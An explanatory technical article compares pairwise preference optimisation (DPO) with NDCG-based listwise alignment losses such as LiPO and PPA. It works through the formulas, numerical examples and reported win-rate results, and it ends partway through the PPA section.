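# Reported gains of NDCG-based alignment methods over pairwise preference optimisation

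## Pairwise training, ranked lists and the NDCG metric

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model to favour the responses that people, or a model standing in for them, judge better. Most methods learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the usual example. Since 2024 several groups have trained on longer ranked lists, using losses derived from Normalized Discounted Cumulative Gain (NDCG), a score that search-engine researchers use to grade rankings. These groups report higher win rates than pairwise training gives.

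Three studies supply most of the evidence. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) keeps DPO's pairwise loss but weights the pairs by their effect on the ranking score. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (PPA; Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) trains on a smooth approximation of NDCG. *Direct Ranking Preference Optimization* (DRPO), a 2024 preprint, combines a differentiable NDCG loss with a new rule for scoring responses. The models in the LiPO and PPA papers have between 0.5 and 11 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so the results may not carry over to current frontier systems.

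### How preference data are made

Preference training starts with a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which has already been trained on examples of good responses. Developers sample two or more responses to each prompt in a set and collect labels indicating which are better.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the SFT model writes two responses and a person picks one. In practice, many groups reuse public data. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless set, for instance, holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses, one of which a person marked as preferred. The model that wrote those responses is unknown, so the data may not resemble what the model in training would write. Rafailov and colleagues reduced this mismatch by first fine-tuning their starting model on the preferred responses.

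Preference data extends naturally from pairs to lists. A person can rank several responses to a long prompt after reading it once, and sampling many responses to one prompt is easy. A reward model, a separate network that predicts human preferences, can label as many responses as the developers generate. Some reward models score each response directly. Others compare two responses at a time; Liu and colleagues used one of these on every pair in the list and labelled each response with its average probability of winning. The two papers write the label as ψ, a number between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Zhao and colleagues list as one of their limitations that a reward model may not match the preferences of real people, and that its errors go into the training data.

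### The DPO loss and the implicit reward

DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which every response has a hidden reward r and a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here σ is the logistic function, so equal rewards give a probability of 0.5 and a much higher reward for A gives a probability close to 1.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. Developers fit a reward model to the human choices, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model (the "policy") produce responses with high reward, subject to a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues exploited the fact that this second step has an exact solution. The best policy π gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

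π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can afford to compute. But it depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt it appears on both sides and cancels. What is left is the implicit reward,

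s(y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

and the DPO loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

−log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l)),

averaged over the dataset. No separate reward model enters the calculation, and there is no reinforcement-learning loop. The penalty for drift survives in the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the implicit rewards become 0.5 and −0.5, their difference is 1, and the loss falls to 0.313. Each training step pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down in proportion to σ(s(y_l) − s(y_w)), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 after this change.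 Pairs that the model already orders well therefore count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

The implicit reward measures how much the policy has changed a response's probability relative to the reference model, not the probability itself. If the reference model strongly favoured the worse response, the policy can rank the two responses correctly by implicit reward and still be more likely to generate the worse one.

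### From one pair to a list

With K responses to a prompt, there is more than one way to apply DPO. Let s₁ be the implicit reward of the response with the highest label, s₂ that of the response with the next highest, and so on down to s_K. Zhao and colleagues describe the options as follows.

| Pairs used | Loss for one prompt | Comparisons when K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst (single-pair DPO) | −log σ(s₁ − s_K) | 1 |
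| Best against each other response | average of −log σ(s₁ − s_j) over all j > 1 | 7 |
| All pairs (all-pairs DPO) | average of −log σ(s_i − s_j) over all i < j | 28 |

They also tested a mirror image of the middle row, in which every other response competes against the worst.

Single-pair DPO ignores six of the eight responses. Pairing the best response with each of the others uses all eight, and Zhao and colleagues point out that this matches, on average, a common way of building pairwise datasets, which keeps the top response and draws one of the rest at random. Its weakness is that it treats good responses that are not the best the same as bad ones. At the first training step every pair has the same weight, so training pushes the best response up seven times and each of the others down once, the second-best as hard as the worst. All-pairs DPO handles this more sensibly, with net pushes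 (wins minus losses) of 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7 from the best response to the worst.

This matters for reading the results, because papers use "DPO" for any of these. Liu and colleagues use all-pairs DPO as their main baseline, which for a list of two is ordinary DPO. A win over single-pair DPO is weaker evidence for a new loss, since the new loss then also has more responses to learn from. (There is also a version of DPO for whole rankings, which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all, then the best of what remains, and so on.)

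Zhao and colleagues argue that even all-pairs DPO cannot guarantee the right order. Their example has three responses, from best to worst, with implicit rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The last two are in the wrong order, yet the average loss is 0.662, below the 0.693 for a single tied pair. The example shows that a low loss does not guarantee the right order, but correcting the order by swapping the last two rewards still lowers the loss, to 0.629.

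A more substantial complaint about all-pairs DPO is that it ignores where in the list a mistake falls and how far apart the labels are. Liu and colleagues illustrate the second point with two three-response lists that a loss using only the order cannot distinguish. The first has labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, so there is a clear winner and a clear loser. The second has labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is close to a three-way tie.

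### DCG and NDCG

A similar problem arose earlier in evaluating search engines. *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance* (Järvelin and Kekäläinen, 2002) introduced a measure that credits a search system for putting highly relevant documents first. It adds up the value of the documents, counting highly relevant ones for more than marginally relevant ones, and discounts each by its rank because users are less likely to reach documents further down the list.

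To carry this over to language models, Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the search query, the responses as the documents, and the implicit reward as the score that sorts them. The definitions that the later studies use are:

- The gain of a response with label ψ is 2^ψ − 1.
- The discount at a given rank is 1 / log₂(1 + rank), which is 1 at the top, 0.63 in second place and 0.5 in third.
- Discounted Cumulative Gain (DCG) is the sum over the list of gain times discount.
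- NDCG is DCG divided by the highest DCG the same responses could reach, the one they get when sorted by label. A perfect order scores 1.

Take three responses A, B and C with labels 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Their gains are 1, 0.414 and 0. In the correct order, the DCG is 1 × 1 + 0.414 × 0.63 + 0 × 0.5 = 1.261. If the model swaps A and B, the DCG is 0.414 × 1 + 1 × 0.63 = 1.045 and the NDCG is 1.045 / 1.261, or about 0.83. If it swaps B and C instead, the DCG is 1 + 0.414 × 0.5 = 1.207 and the NDCG is about 0.96. The labels differ by 0.5 in both swapped pairs, but the mistake at the top lowers the NDCG four times as much. The NDCG scores for the six possible orders are as follows.

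| Order the model gives | Pairs in the wrong order | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1.00 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.96 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.83 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.72 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.66 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.60 |

NDCG also distinguishes between the two lists that Liu and colleagues describe. Swapping the top two responses lowers NDCG to 0.83 when the labels are (0.99, 0.50, 0.01), but only to 0.996 when they are (0.51, 0.50, 0.49).

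The exact formula matters more than its routine use suggests. Järvelin and Kekäläinen used the raw relevance score as the gain and divided it by the logarithm of the rank, with no discount in first place. With a base-2 logarithm, second place has no discount either, so swapping the top two documents leaves the total unchanged. The heavy penalty for a mistake at the top comes from a later variant that uses the logarithm of 1 + rank. The exponential gain has little effect when labels run from 0 to 1, where it only lowers the middle label from 0.5 to 0.41. On a relevance scale of 0 to 3, it would make the best document worth seven times as much as a marginal one, instead of three times.

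The worst possible order in the example still has an NDCG of 0.60, because the labels and discounts keep the minimum well above zero. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that, with a logarithmic discount, NDCG approaches 1 for every ranking function as the number of items grows, but also shows that the metric can still consistently distinguish better ranking functions from worse ones. An NDCG of 0.9 on a list of eight responses is therefore not directly comparable with 0.9 on a list of two.

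The reason NDCG gives more weight to the top of a list may not apply to language models. Search users read down a list and stop, so the top results matter most. A chatbot user usually sees a single response, and the list exists only during training. The order among good responses plausibly matters more than the order among bad ones, since a well-trained model should rarely produce the bad ones, but this is a hypothesis for the experiments to test.

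### Why NDCG cannot be a loss as it stands

Training a neural network requires a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would improve the loss. NDCG provides no useful gradient because it depends on the scores only through the order they produce, and a small change in the scores usually doesn't change that order.

Suppose the policy gives B an implicit reward of 2.0, A 1.0 and C 0.5. The NDCG is 0.83. Raising A's reward to 1.5 or 1.9 is progress, but the NDCG stays at 0.83 until A's reward passes 2.0, then jumps to 1. *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues) describes ranking metrics as "either flat or discontinuous everywhere". The gradient is zero where the metric is flat and undefined at the jumps.

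Researchers have two ways around this. One, used by LiPO, keeps a smooth pairwise loss and multiplies each pair's loss by a lambda weight, the amount by which DCG would change if the two responses swapped places. The idea goes back to *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, by Burges, Ragno and Le. They tried ten weighting rules on web-search data and kept the one that performed best, which scaled a pairwise loss by the NDCG gain from a swap.

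The other remedy replaces the sort with a smooth approximation, so that a response moves gradually between ranks and the whole metric has a gradient. PPA does this with NeuralNDCG, which it compares with an alternative, ApproxNDCG, while DRPO uses differentiable sorting networks. Burges and colleagues considered smoothing but thought the sort made it very challenging, partly because a query can return a very large number of documents. List size is much less of a problem with eight responses to a prompt.

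### What a win rate measures

None of these studies bases its main claim on NDCG. They train models with different losses and compare win rates. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's, so it depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judge as well as the model. The summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, all with DPO models trained on Reddit posts, show how much it can vary. In the table, PPO refers to a model trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

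| Opponent | Prompts | Judge | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | Reddit posts | GPT-4, asked also about concision | about 61% |
| PPO model | Reddit posts | People | 58% |
| PPO model | Reddit posts | GPT-4, asked also about concision | 54% |
| PPO model | Reddit posts | GPT-4, simple question | 47% |
| Reference summaries | News articles | GPT-4, asked also about concision | 36% |

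The sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the writing, also varied: it was 0 for the comparisons with reference summaries and 0.25 for those with PPO. The three rows against PPO therefore share a temperature and differ only in the judge. In those rows, rewording the question to GPT-4 is enough to turn a narrow DPO win into a narrow loss. Rafailov and colleagues explain that, under the simple question, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Human judgements also varied, with people agreeing 65% of the time when several of them judged the same DPO and PPO summaries.

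DPO's win rate fell to 36% on news articles, but the new prompts may not be the only cause, because the reference summaries also changed and may be harder to beat. PPO scored 26% on the same articles, so DPO was still the better method there.

Similar caution applies to the ranking studies. Liu and colleagues measured win rates against the reference text used as the fine-tuning target, while Zhao and colleagues mostly measured them against the SFT model's output. A 65% win rate therefore means something different in each paper, and only comparisons within a study that use the same judge can show the effect of the loss.

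Win rates also vary by chance. If a judge prefers a model on a share p of n prompts, the standard error of the win rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues use, has 805 prompts, so a 60% win rate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 805) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.4 points. The formula covers only variation from the choice of prompts, not from retraining the model with a different random seed.

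A fair comparison also depends on how the models were trained. A model trained on eight responses per prompt gets more information than one trained on two, and a new scoring rule could help a pairwise loss as much as a listwise one. Differences in tuning can also produce a gap. Rafailov and colleagues said that they had not meaningfully tuned β for DPO in their summarisation experiments, and that the results might understate what DPO could do. Baselines in later papers can be undertuned too. The question for LiPO, PPA and DRPO is therefore whether a loss based on NDCG produces a better model than a pairwise loss, given the same responses, labels and tuning effort.

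## The LiPO study: lambda-weighted pairs against DPO

Of the three main studies, LiPO (Listwise Preference Optimization) comes closest to a controlled test of the loss. Liu and colleagues at Google Research and Google DeepMind released it as a preprint in 2024 and published the final version at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. The study compares seven losses on the same lists of responses. Its proposed loss, LiPO-λ, differs from all-pairs DPO only in giving each pair its own weight.

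### The lambda-weighted loss

For each prompt, all-pairs DPO takes every pair in which response i has a higher label than response j and adds up

log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))),

where s is the implicit reward. This is the familiar DPO loss, −log σ(s_i − s_j), written out in full. LiPO-λ multiplies each term by a lambda weight Δ_ij before adding:

loss = Σ Δ_ij · log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))), over all pairs with ψ_i > ψ_j.

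The weight is the change in DCG when the two responses swap places. Write G for a response's gain (2^ψ − 1) and d for the discount at its current rank. Before the swap the pair contributes G_i·d_i + G_j·d_j to the DCG, and afterwards it contributes G_i·d_j + G_j·d_i. No other response moves, so the size of the change is

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| · |d_i − d_j|.

A pair therefore needs two things to get a large weight: labels that are far apart, and ranks with very different discounts.

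In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have labels 1.0, 0.5 and 0. If the model ranks them correctly, their gains are 1, 0.414 and 0, and their discounts are 1, 0.631 and 0.5.

- A against B: 0.586 × 0.369 ≈ 0.22
- B against C: 0.414 × 0.131 ≈ 0.05
- A against C: 1 × 0.5 = 0.50

All-pairs DPO would give each of these pairs a weight of 1. (The formula for LiPO-λ in the paper has an extra minus sign in front, which would train the model to prefer the worse response. The unweighted loss a page earlier has the correct sign.)

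The effect is larger with eight responses, the number that Liu and colleagues used. If the labels are evenly spaced from 0.94 down to 0.06 and the model ranks the responses correctly, the seven pairs that include the top response carry 67% of the total weight, compared with 25% (7 of 28) in all-pairs DPO. The pair of the two worst responses carries about 0.05%.

This weighting changes how strongly training pushes each response up or down. While the implicit rewards are still close together, the net pushes of all-pairs DPO fall in equal steps from 7 for the best response to −7 for the worst. Those of LiPO-λ, scaled so that the best response again gets 7, are 7, 2.0, 0.3, −0.6, −1.3, −1.9, −2.5 and −3.0. The fourth-best response, which all-pairs DPO makes slightly more likely, becomes slightly less likely. LiPO-λ sits between all-pairs DPO and the simpler scheme of pairing the best response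 with each of the others, but unlike that scheme it still strongly favours a good runner-up over a bad response.

The weights also differ from prompt to prompt, because LiPO-λ uses DCG without dividing by its maximum. Suppose the reward model is certain about every pair for one prompt, but for another gives the better response only a 60% chance of winning each comparison. The gap in gain between the best and worst of the eight responses is 0.87 for the first prompt and 0.17 for the second, so the first counts about five times as much in training. All-pairs DPO weights the two prompts equally. LiPO-λ's weighting may help when labels are noisy, since it gives little weight to close pairs, which a reward model is more likely to get wrong.

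With a list of two responses, the ranks are always first and second, so the discount part of the weight is constant. LiPO-λ then becomes ordinary DPO with each pair weighted by the difference in gain between its two responses.

### How the weights change during training

The ranks in the formula come from the model's current implicit rewards, not from the labels, so the weights change as training reorders the responses. The table gives the weights for the same three responses under four of the six possible orders.

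| Order by the model's current scores | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| B, A, C | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| A, C, B | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| C, B, A (reversed) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

When A and B hold the top two places, the pair's weight is the same whichever ranks first. The lambda weight measures how much swapping the two responses would change DCG, and the logistic term log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))) corrects the order when it is wrong.

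The best response, A, gets less total weight when the model wrongly ranks B first. The combined weight of A's two pairs falls from 0.72 to 0.35, because A and C now sit next to each other near the bottom, where the discount hardly changes from one rank to the next. The logistic term gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order, which offsets some of this, but probably not much at the β of 0.05 that Liu and colleagues used. At that setting, even a difference of 10 between two responses' log-ratios changes the logistic weight only from 0.50 to 0.38 if the order is right, or to 0.62 if it is wrong. The lambda weights in the eight-response example, by comparison, differ by a factor of about 350.

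Liu and colleagues computed their losses with Rax, an open-source library of ranking functions. *Ranking Losses*, part of the Rax documentation, explains that ranks have no gradient because sorting has none. The weights therefore act as fixed numbers at each training step, and the gradient flows only through the logistic term. The weights jump when two scores swap order. They also don't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so implicit rewards of 0.001, 0 and −0.001 produce the same weights as 5, 0 and −5.

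This matters most at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero. By default, Rax leaves tied items in the order they appear in the data. If the responses are stored in the order the model produced them, the first set of weights is effectively random. If they are stored best first, training starts with the weights for a perfect ranking. The ties break after the first few updates, so the effect on the final model is probably small.

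Liu and colleagues could have taken the ranks from the labels and kept the weights fixed. They chose weights that change because Burges and colleagues had found, in web search, that changing weights made ranking metrics easier to optimise and gave better results.

Reproducing the loss with Rax requires choosing between two functions for DCG weights. The one that matches the formula above follows Burges and colleagues. The other, which Rax labels "lambdaloss", follows the later work of Wang and colleagues and depends on how many places apart two responses are. In the correctly ordered example, it would give weights of 0.22 for A against B, 0.15 for B against C, and 0.13 for A against C, so A against C would have the smallest weight instead of the largest, as it does under LiPO-λ. The names are confusing because Liu and colleagues describe their settings as the original LambdaLoss configuration.

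### Design of the comparison

The experiments cover two tasks. The Reddit TL;DR task is to write a short summary of a forum post, and its data has 117,000 fine-tuning examples and 93,000 human preferences between summaries. The AnthropicHH task uses the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, which has 161,000 training examples. The team used its preferred responses as fine-tuning targets.

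Most of the results come from Google's T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it, then sampled eight responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. A reward model built on T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, labelled the responses by comparing them in pairs. The team trained a separate copy of the fine-tuned model with each of the seven losses, and later repeated the comparison for three of them with T5-XXL as the policy.

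The reward model, trained on human preferences, picked the preferred response in 73% of held-out human comparisons for summaries and 70% for dialogue. Every loss in the study inherits its errors, but LiPO-λ uses the size of the labels as well as their order, so it depends more on how well calibrated the reward model is.

The study's main strength is its baseline. DPO trained on all 28 pairs from the same eight responses that LiPO-λ used, with the same labels and the same β. Matching the number of responses matters because longer lists also helped DPO in this study. Any gap between the two methods must therefore come from LiPO-λ's weighting of the pairs, chance, or differences in how well the training settings suited each loss.

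Shared settings may not suit both losses equally. In the eight-response example, the average lambda weight is about 0.13, which makes the LiPO-λ loss and its gradient much smaller than DPO's. Unless the optimiser rescales the gradients, the same learning rate produces smaller steps for LiPO-λ.

LiPO-λ's weights also reflect how far apart the labels are, which DPO ignores. A loss could use that information without any ranking metric, for example by weighting each pair by the difference between its two labels, an option available in Rax. Liu and colleagues tested a similar weight, which keeps DCG's gain but drops its discount, and found that the full DCG weight did better.

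All training was offline. The fine-tuned model generated the responses before preference training began, and the lists stayed the same while the policy changed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest sampling responses from the model during training as future work.

### Automatic results

Two automatic judges compared each trained model's output with the fine-tuning target. The proxy judge was the T5-XXL reward model that had labelled the training data, so it favours any method that fits those labels closely. The other was a large instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, prompted with a few worked examples. The team queried it eight times for each comparison, reversing the order of the two responses in four of the queries to reduce the effect of presentation order. They scored each answer as 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and used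 the average to decide the result.

The table gives win rates in percent with 95% intervals. List-MLE is the Plackett–Luce version of DPO.

| Policy and task | Judge | All-pairs DPO | List-MLE | LiPO-λ | LiPO-λ minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, TL;DR | Proxy | 88.52 ± 0.74 | 88.27 ± 0.76 | 90.60 ± 0.65 | 2.08 |
| T5-large, TL;DR | PaLM 2 | 67.09 ± 1.17 | 67.13 ± 1.08 | 68.26 ± 1.05 | 1.17 |
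| T5-large, AnthropicHH | Proxy | 91.11 ± 0.66 | 90.61 ± 0.72 | 92.60 ± 0.62 | 1.49 |
| T5-large, AnthropicHH | PaLM 2 | 44.80 ± 1.00 | 43.25 ± 1.02 | 47.90 ± 0.98 | 3.10 |
| T5-XXL, TL;DR | Proxy | 96.22 ± 0.43 | 96.00 ± 0.45 | 97.32 ± 0.36 | 1.10 |
| T5-XXL, TL;DR | PaLM 2 | 82.38 ± 0.85 | 81.96 ± 0.92 | 83.79 ± 0.88 | 1.41 |
| T5-XXL, AnthropicHH | Proxy | 97.48 ± 0.34 | 97.28 ± 0.37 | 98.27 ± 0.29 | 0.79 |
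| T5-XXL, AnthropicHH | PaLM 2 | 68.81 ± 0.94 | 68.84 ± 0.91 | 69.81 ± 0.91 | 1.00 |

LiPO-λ has the highest score in every row, but the margins are small. Under the proxy judge, its interval never overlaps with DPO's. Under PaLM 2, the intervals are clearly separate only for T5-large on AnthropicHH, where the gap is 3.1 points. If the two scores in each row are treated as independent, the PaLM 2 gap is 1.2 ± 1.6 points for T5-large on TL;DR, 1.4 ± 1.2 for T5-XXL on TL;DR and 1.0 ± 1.3 for T5-XXL on AnthropicHH. Two of the ranges include zero. All three are probably somewhat too wide, because both models answered the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

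The eight rows describe four pairs of trained models, each scored by two judges, so they are not eight separate confirmations. LiPO-λ won all four comparisons, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if the two losses were equally good. The interval widths under PaLM 2 are close to what the usual standard-error formula gives for about 6,000 summarisation prompts and 9,000 dialogues, so the intervals do not cover chance variation between training runs.

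The gap under the proxy judge is smaller for the larger model on both tasks, but win rates above 96% leave little room for improvement. PaLM 2 scores are lower, and with the larger model their gap widened from 1.2 to 1.4 points on TL;DR but narrowed from 3.1 to 1.0 on AnthropicHH. Two model sizes are too few to show whether the advantage shrinks with scale.

Model size mattered much more than the choice of loss. Moving from T5-large to T5-XXL raised DPO's win rate, as judged by PaLM 2, by 15 points on TL;DR and 24 points on AnthropicHH. Human raters also chose LiPO-λ more often than DPO, though that evidence has complications.

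### The other losses

The list-MLE results make it harder to attribute the gains to listwise training itself. List-MLE learns from the whole ranking at once, yet all-pairs DPO scored higher in six of the eight rows, and list-MLE led by less than 0.05 points in the other two. Liu and colleagues attribute this to list-MLE enforcing a complete order without regard to the label values. That can be only part of the explanation, because all-pairs DPO ignores label values too. They add that a pairwise loss may be less prone to bad behaviour across a whole list, but do not test this separately.

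Using the label values is not enough on its own either. The table below shows the remaining four losses with T5-large. Three of them use label values. Two of these are pointwise losses, which fit each response's score to its own label, and the third is the softmax loss, which compares the whole list. The pairwise hinge loss, from the SLiC method, uses only the order of the responses and stops pushing a pair apart once the better response leads by a margin of 1.

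| Loss | TL;DR, proxy | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | AnthropicHH, proxy | AnthropicHH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 49.43 ± 1.18 | 39.94 ± 1.22 | 57.55 ± 1.22 | 21.97 ± 0.85 |
| Pointwise sigmoid | 64.14 ± 1.16 | 49.28 ± 1.27 | 71.35 ± 1.11 | 25.72 ± 0.87 |
| Softmax | 75.40 ± 0.98 | 58.60 ± 1.22 | 73.21 ± 1.07 | 28.87 ± 0.95 |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.23 ± 0.78 | 67.16 ± 1.15 | 89.68 ± 0.72 | 42.07 ± 1.01 |

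The formula for the squared-error loss plausibly explains its weakness. The loss is lowest when each implicit reward equals the response's label, and labels are never negative. Minimising it therefore pushes the policy to make every sampled response, even the worst, at least as likely as before, whereas the aim is to move probability from bad responses to good ones.

The softmax loss is listwise and uses label values, as LiPO-λ does, but it finished far behind the pairwise methods. Liu and colleagues explain that it works best when only a few items in a list have a positive label, as with clicks on search results. Here nearly every response has a substantial label. The softmax loss stops separating the scores once they are far enough apart to match the shares that the labels imply, whereas a logistic pairwise loss keeps pushing them apart.

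The seven losses fall into two groups. All-pairs DPO, the hinge loss, list-MLE and LiPO-λ score within 1.2 points of one another on TL;DR under PaLM 2, and the other three trail by at least 8 points. On this task, picking a loss from the stronger group matters far more than adding lambda weights to DPO. On AnthropicHH the stronger group is more spread out, with almost 6 points between LiPO-λ and the hinge loss.

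### A test with human rankings

Liu and colleagues also compared LiPO-λ with DPO on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which people ranked alternative replies to the same message. These human rankings replace the reward model's labels, which removes the concern that LiPO-λ merely fits that model's scores more closely. LiPO-λ had a win rate of 27.10% and DPO 25.48%.

The test had only 155 prompts, so the difference of 1.62 points amounts to two or three prompts. At that sample size, each win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The difference is in the same direction as in the larger experiments, but one this small could easily occur by chance if the two losses were equally good.

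Human rankings also remove part of what distinguishes LiPO-λ, because they record which reply is better but not by how much. Liu and colleagues turn a ranking into labels by counting each win as 1 and each loss as 0, then averaging over the list. Three ranked replies always get labels of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whether the best one is outstanding or barely ahead. LiPO-λ can still put more weight on the top of the list, but its weights no longer reflect how much better one reply is than another.

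## The PPA study: a smoothed NDCG loss against pairwise losses

LiPO-λ keeps DPO's pairwise loss and changes only the weights, whereas PPA replaces that loss with an approximation of NDCG itself. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) first presented the method as OPO in a preprint, *Ordinal Preference Optimization*. The final version, which renamed the method PPA and added more experiments, appeared at EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, in November 2025.

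The loss comes from web search, where *NeuralNDCG* (Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski, 2021) introduced it to train search engines directly on the metric used to grade them. It computes NDCG in the usual way, except that it replaces the sort with a smooth approximation called NeuralSort.

### Sorting with a soft permutation matrix

Sorting a list is equivalent to multiplying it by a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row and each column. The 1 in the first row marks the item ranked first, the 1 in the second row marks the item ranked second, and so on. A small change in the scores usually leaves this matrix unchanged, which is why NDCG has no useful gradient.

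NeuralSort, which Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, introduced, replaces the zeros and ones with fractions that vary smoothly with the scores. To fill in row i for a list of K responses, it first computes a number for each response j:

(K + 1 − 2i) · s_j − Σ_k |s_j − s_k|

It then divides these numbers by a temperature τ and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest number getting the largest share. The factor K + 1 − 2i is positive in the top row, which favours high scores, and negative in the bottom row, which favours low scores. The second term, the total distance from one score to all the others, lets the middle rows pick out the middle scores.

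Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with four responses whose scores are 9, 1, 5 and 2. In the first row the factor is 3, so the response with score 9 gets 3 × 9 − (8 + 4 + 7) = 8. The other three get −10, 4 and −5. With a temperature of 1, softmax gives the response with score 9 98% of first place and the response with score 5 the remaining 2%. The full matrix is as follows.

| Rank | Score 9 | Score 1 | Score 5 | Score 2 |
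|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The responses with scores 2 and 1 are close together, so they share the last two places. The other two are almost fully sorted.

Each row adds up to 1, but the columns may not. Here the column sums are within about 2% of 1, but at a temperature of 10 the column for the response with score 9 adds up to only 0.80 and the column for the response with score 2 adds up to 1.12. The loss would then count the first response's gain too little and the second's too much. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski correct this with Sinkhorn scaling, which divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats until all the sums are close to 1. They stop after at most 30 rounds, while Zhao and colleagues use 50 and report that PPA does much worse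 without the scaling.

The last step multiplies the scaled matrix by the responses' gains to give a blended gain for each rank. NeuralNDCG then discounts these blended gains, adds them up and divides the sum by the maximum DCG, as usual. In the example, the four responses have labels of 5, 4, 3 and 2, which give gains of 31, 15, 7 and 3 (the labels used in training range from 0 to 1). The model gives its lowest score to the second-best response, and the exact NDCG is 0.958.

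| Temperature | Sorted scores, NeuralSort alone | Sorted scores after Sinkhorn scaling | Smoothed NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.00, 5.00, 2.00, 1.00 | 9.00, 5.00, 2.00, 1.00 | 0.958 |
| 1 | 8.93, 4.92, 1.85, 1.27 | 8.93, 4.94, 1.86, 1.26 | 0.959 |
| 10 | 6.20, 4.41, 3.00, 2.19 | 6.69, 4.85, 3.21, 2.26 | 0.87 |

(The sorted scores that Zhao and colleagues print for this example match the scaled column, although they present them as the output of NeuralSort.)

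A temperature of 1, which PPA uses in its main experiments, looks nearly exact in this example because most of the scores are several units apart. Implicit rewards are usually much closer together. With β at 0.1, two responses whose log-ratios differ by 10 have implicit rewards only 1 apart. The loss PPA minimises in practice is therefore much smoother than the example suggests, and lowering β has the same effect as raising the temperature.

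### How PPA pushes responses up and down

At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, and each response holds an equal share of every rank. For small changes from that point, the blended gain at rank i is approximately

average gain + (K + 1 − 2i)/τ × covariance of scores and gains.

The first push on each response is therefore proportional to its gain minus the average gain in the list. The rank discounts affect only the overall size of the step. So PPA starts training with no special emphasis on the top of the list, even though NDCG gives the top more weight.

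For the eight evenly spaced labels used earlier, PPA's first pushes, scaled so that the best response gets 7, are 7, 4.7, 2.5, 0.5, −1.3, −3.0, −4.5 and −5.9. The pushes of all-pairs DPO fall in equal steps from 7 to −7, while those of LiPO-λ drop sharply after the best response. PPA therefore starts closer to all-pairs DPO than LiPO-λ does. The discounts start to matter only once the implicit rewards have spread out.

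The two methods differ more when the labels are clustered. Suppose four responses are good, with labels from 0.90 down to 0.87, and four are poor, with labels from 0.20 down to 0.17. PPA pushes the four good ones up almost equally, by 7, 6.8, 6.5 and 6.3. All-pairs DPO still pushes them up by 7, 5, 3 and 1, because it uses only the order of the labels. Zhao and colleagues attribute PPA's advantage to cases like this, arguing that pairwise methods lower the quality of a model's output when they treat good responses as negative examples.

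PPA also handles mistakes differently. For a list of two responses at a temperature of 1, its loss reduces to

−σ(s_w − s_l)

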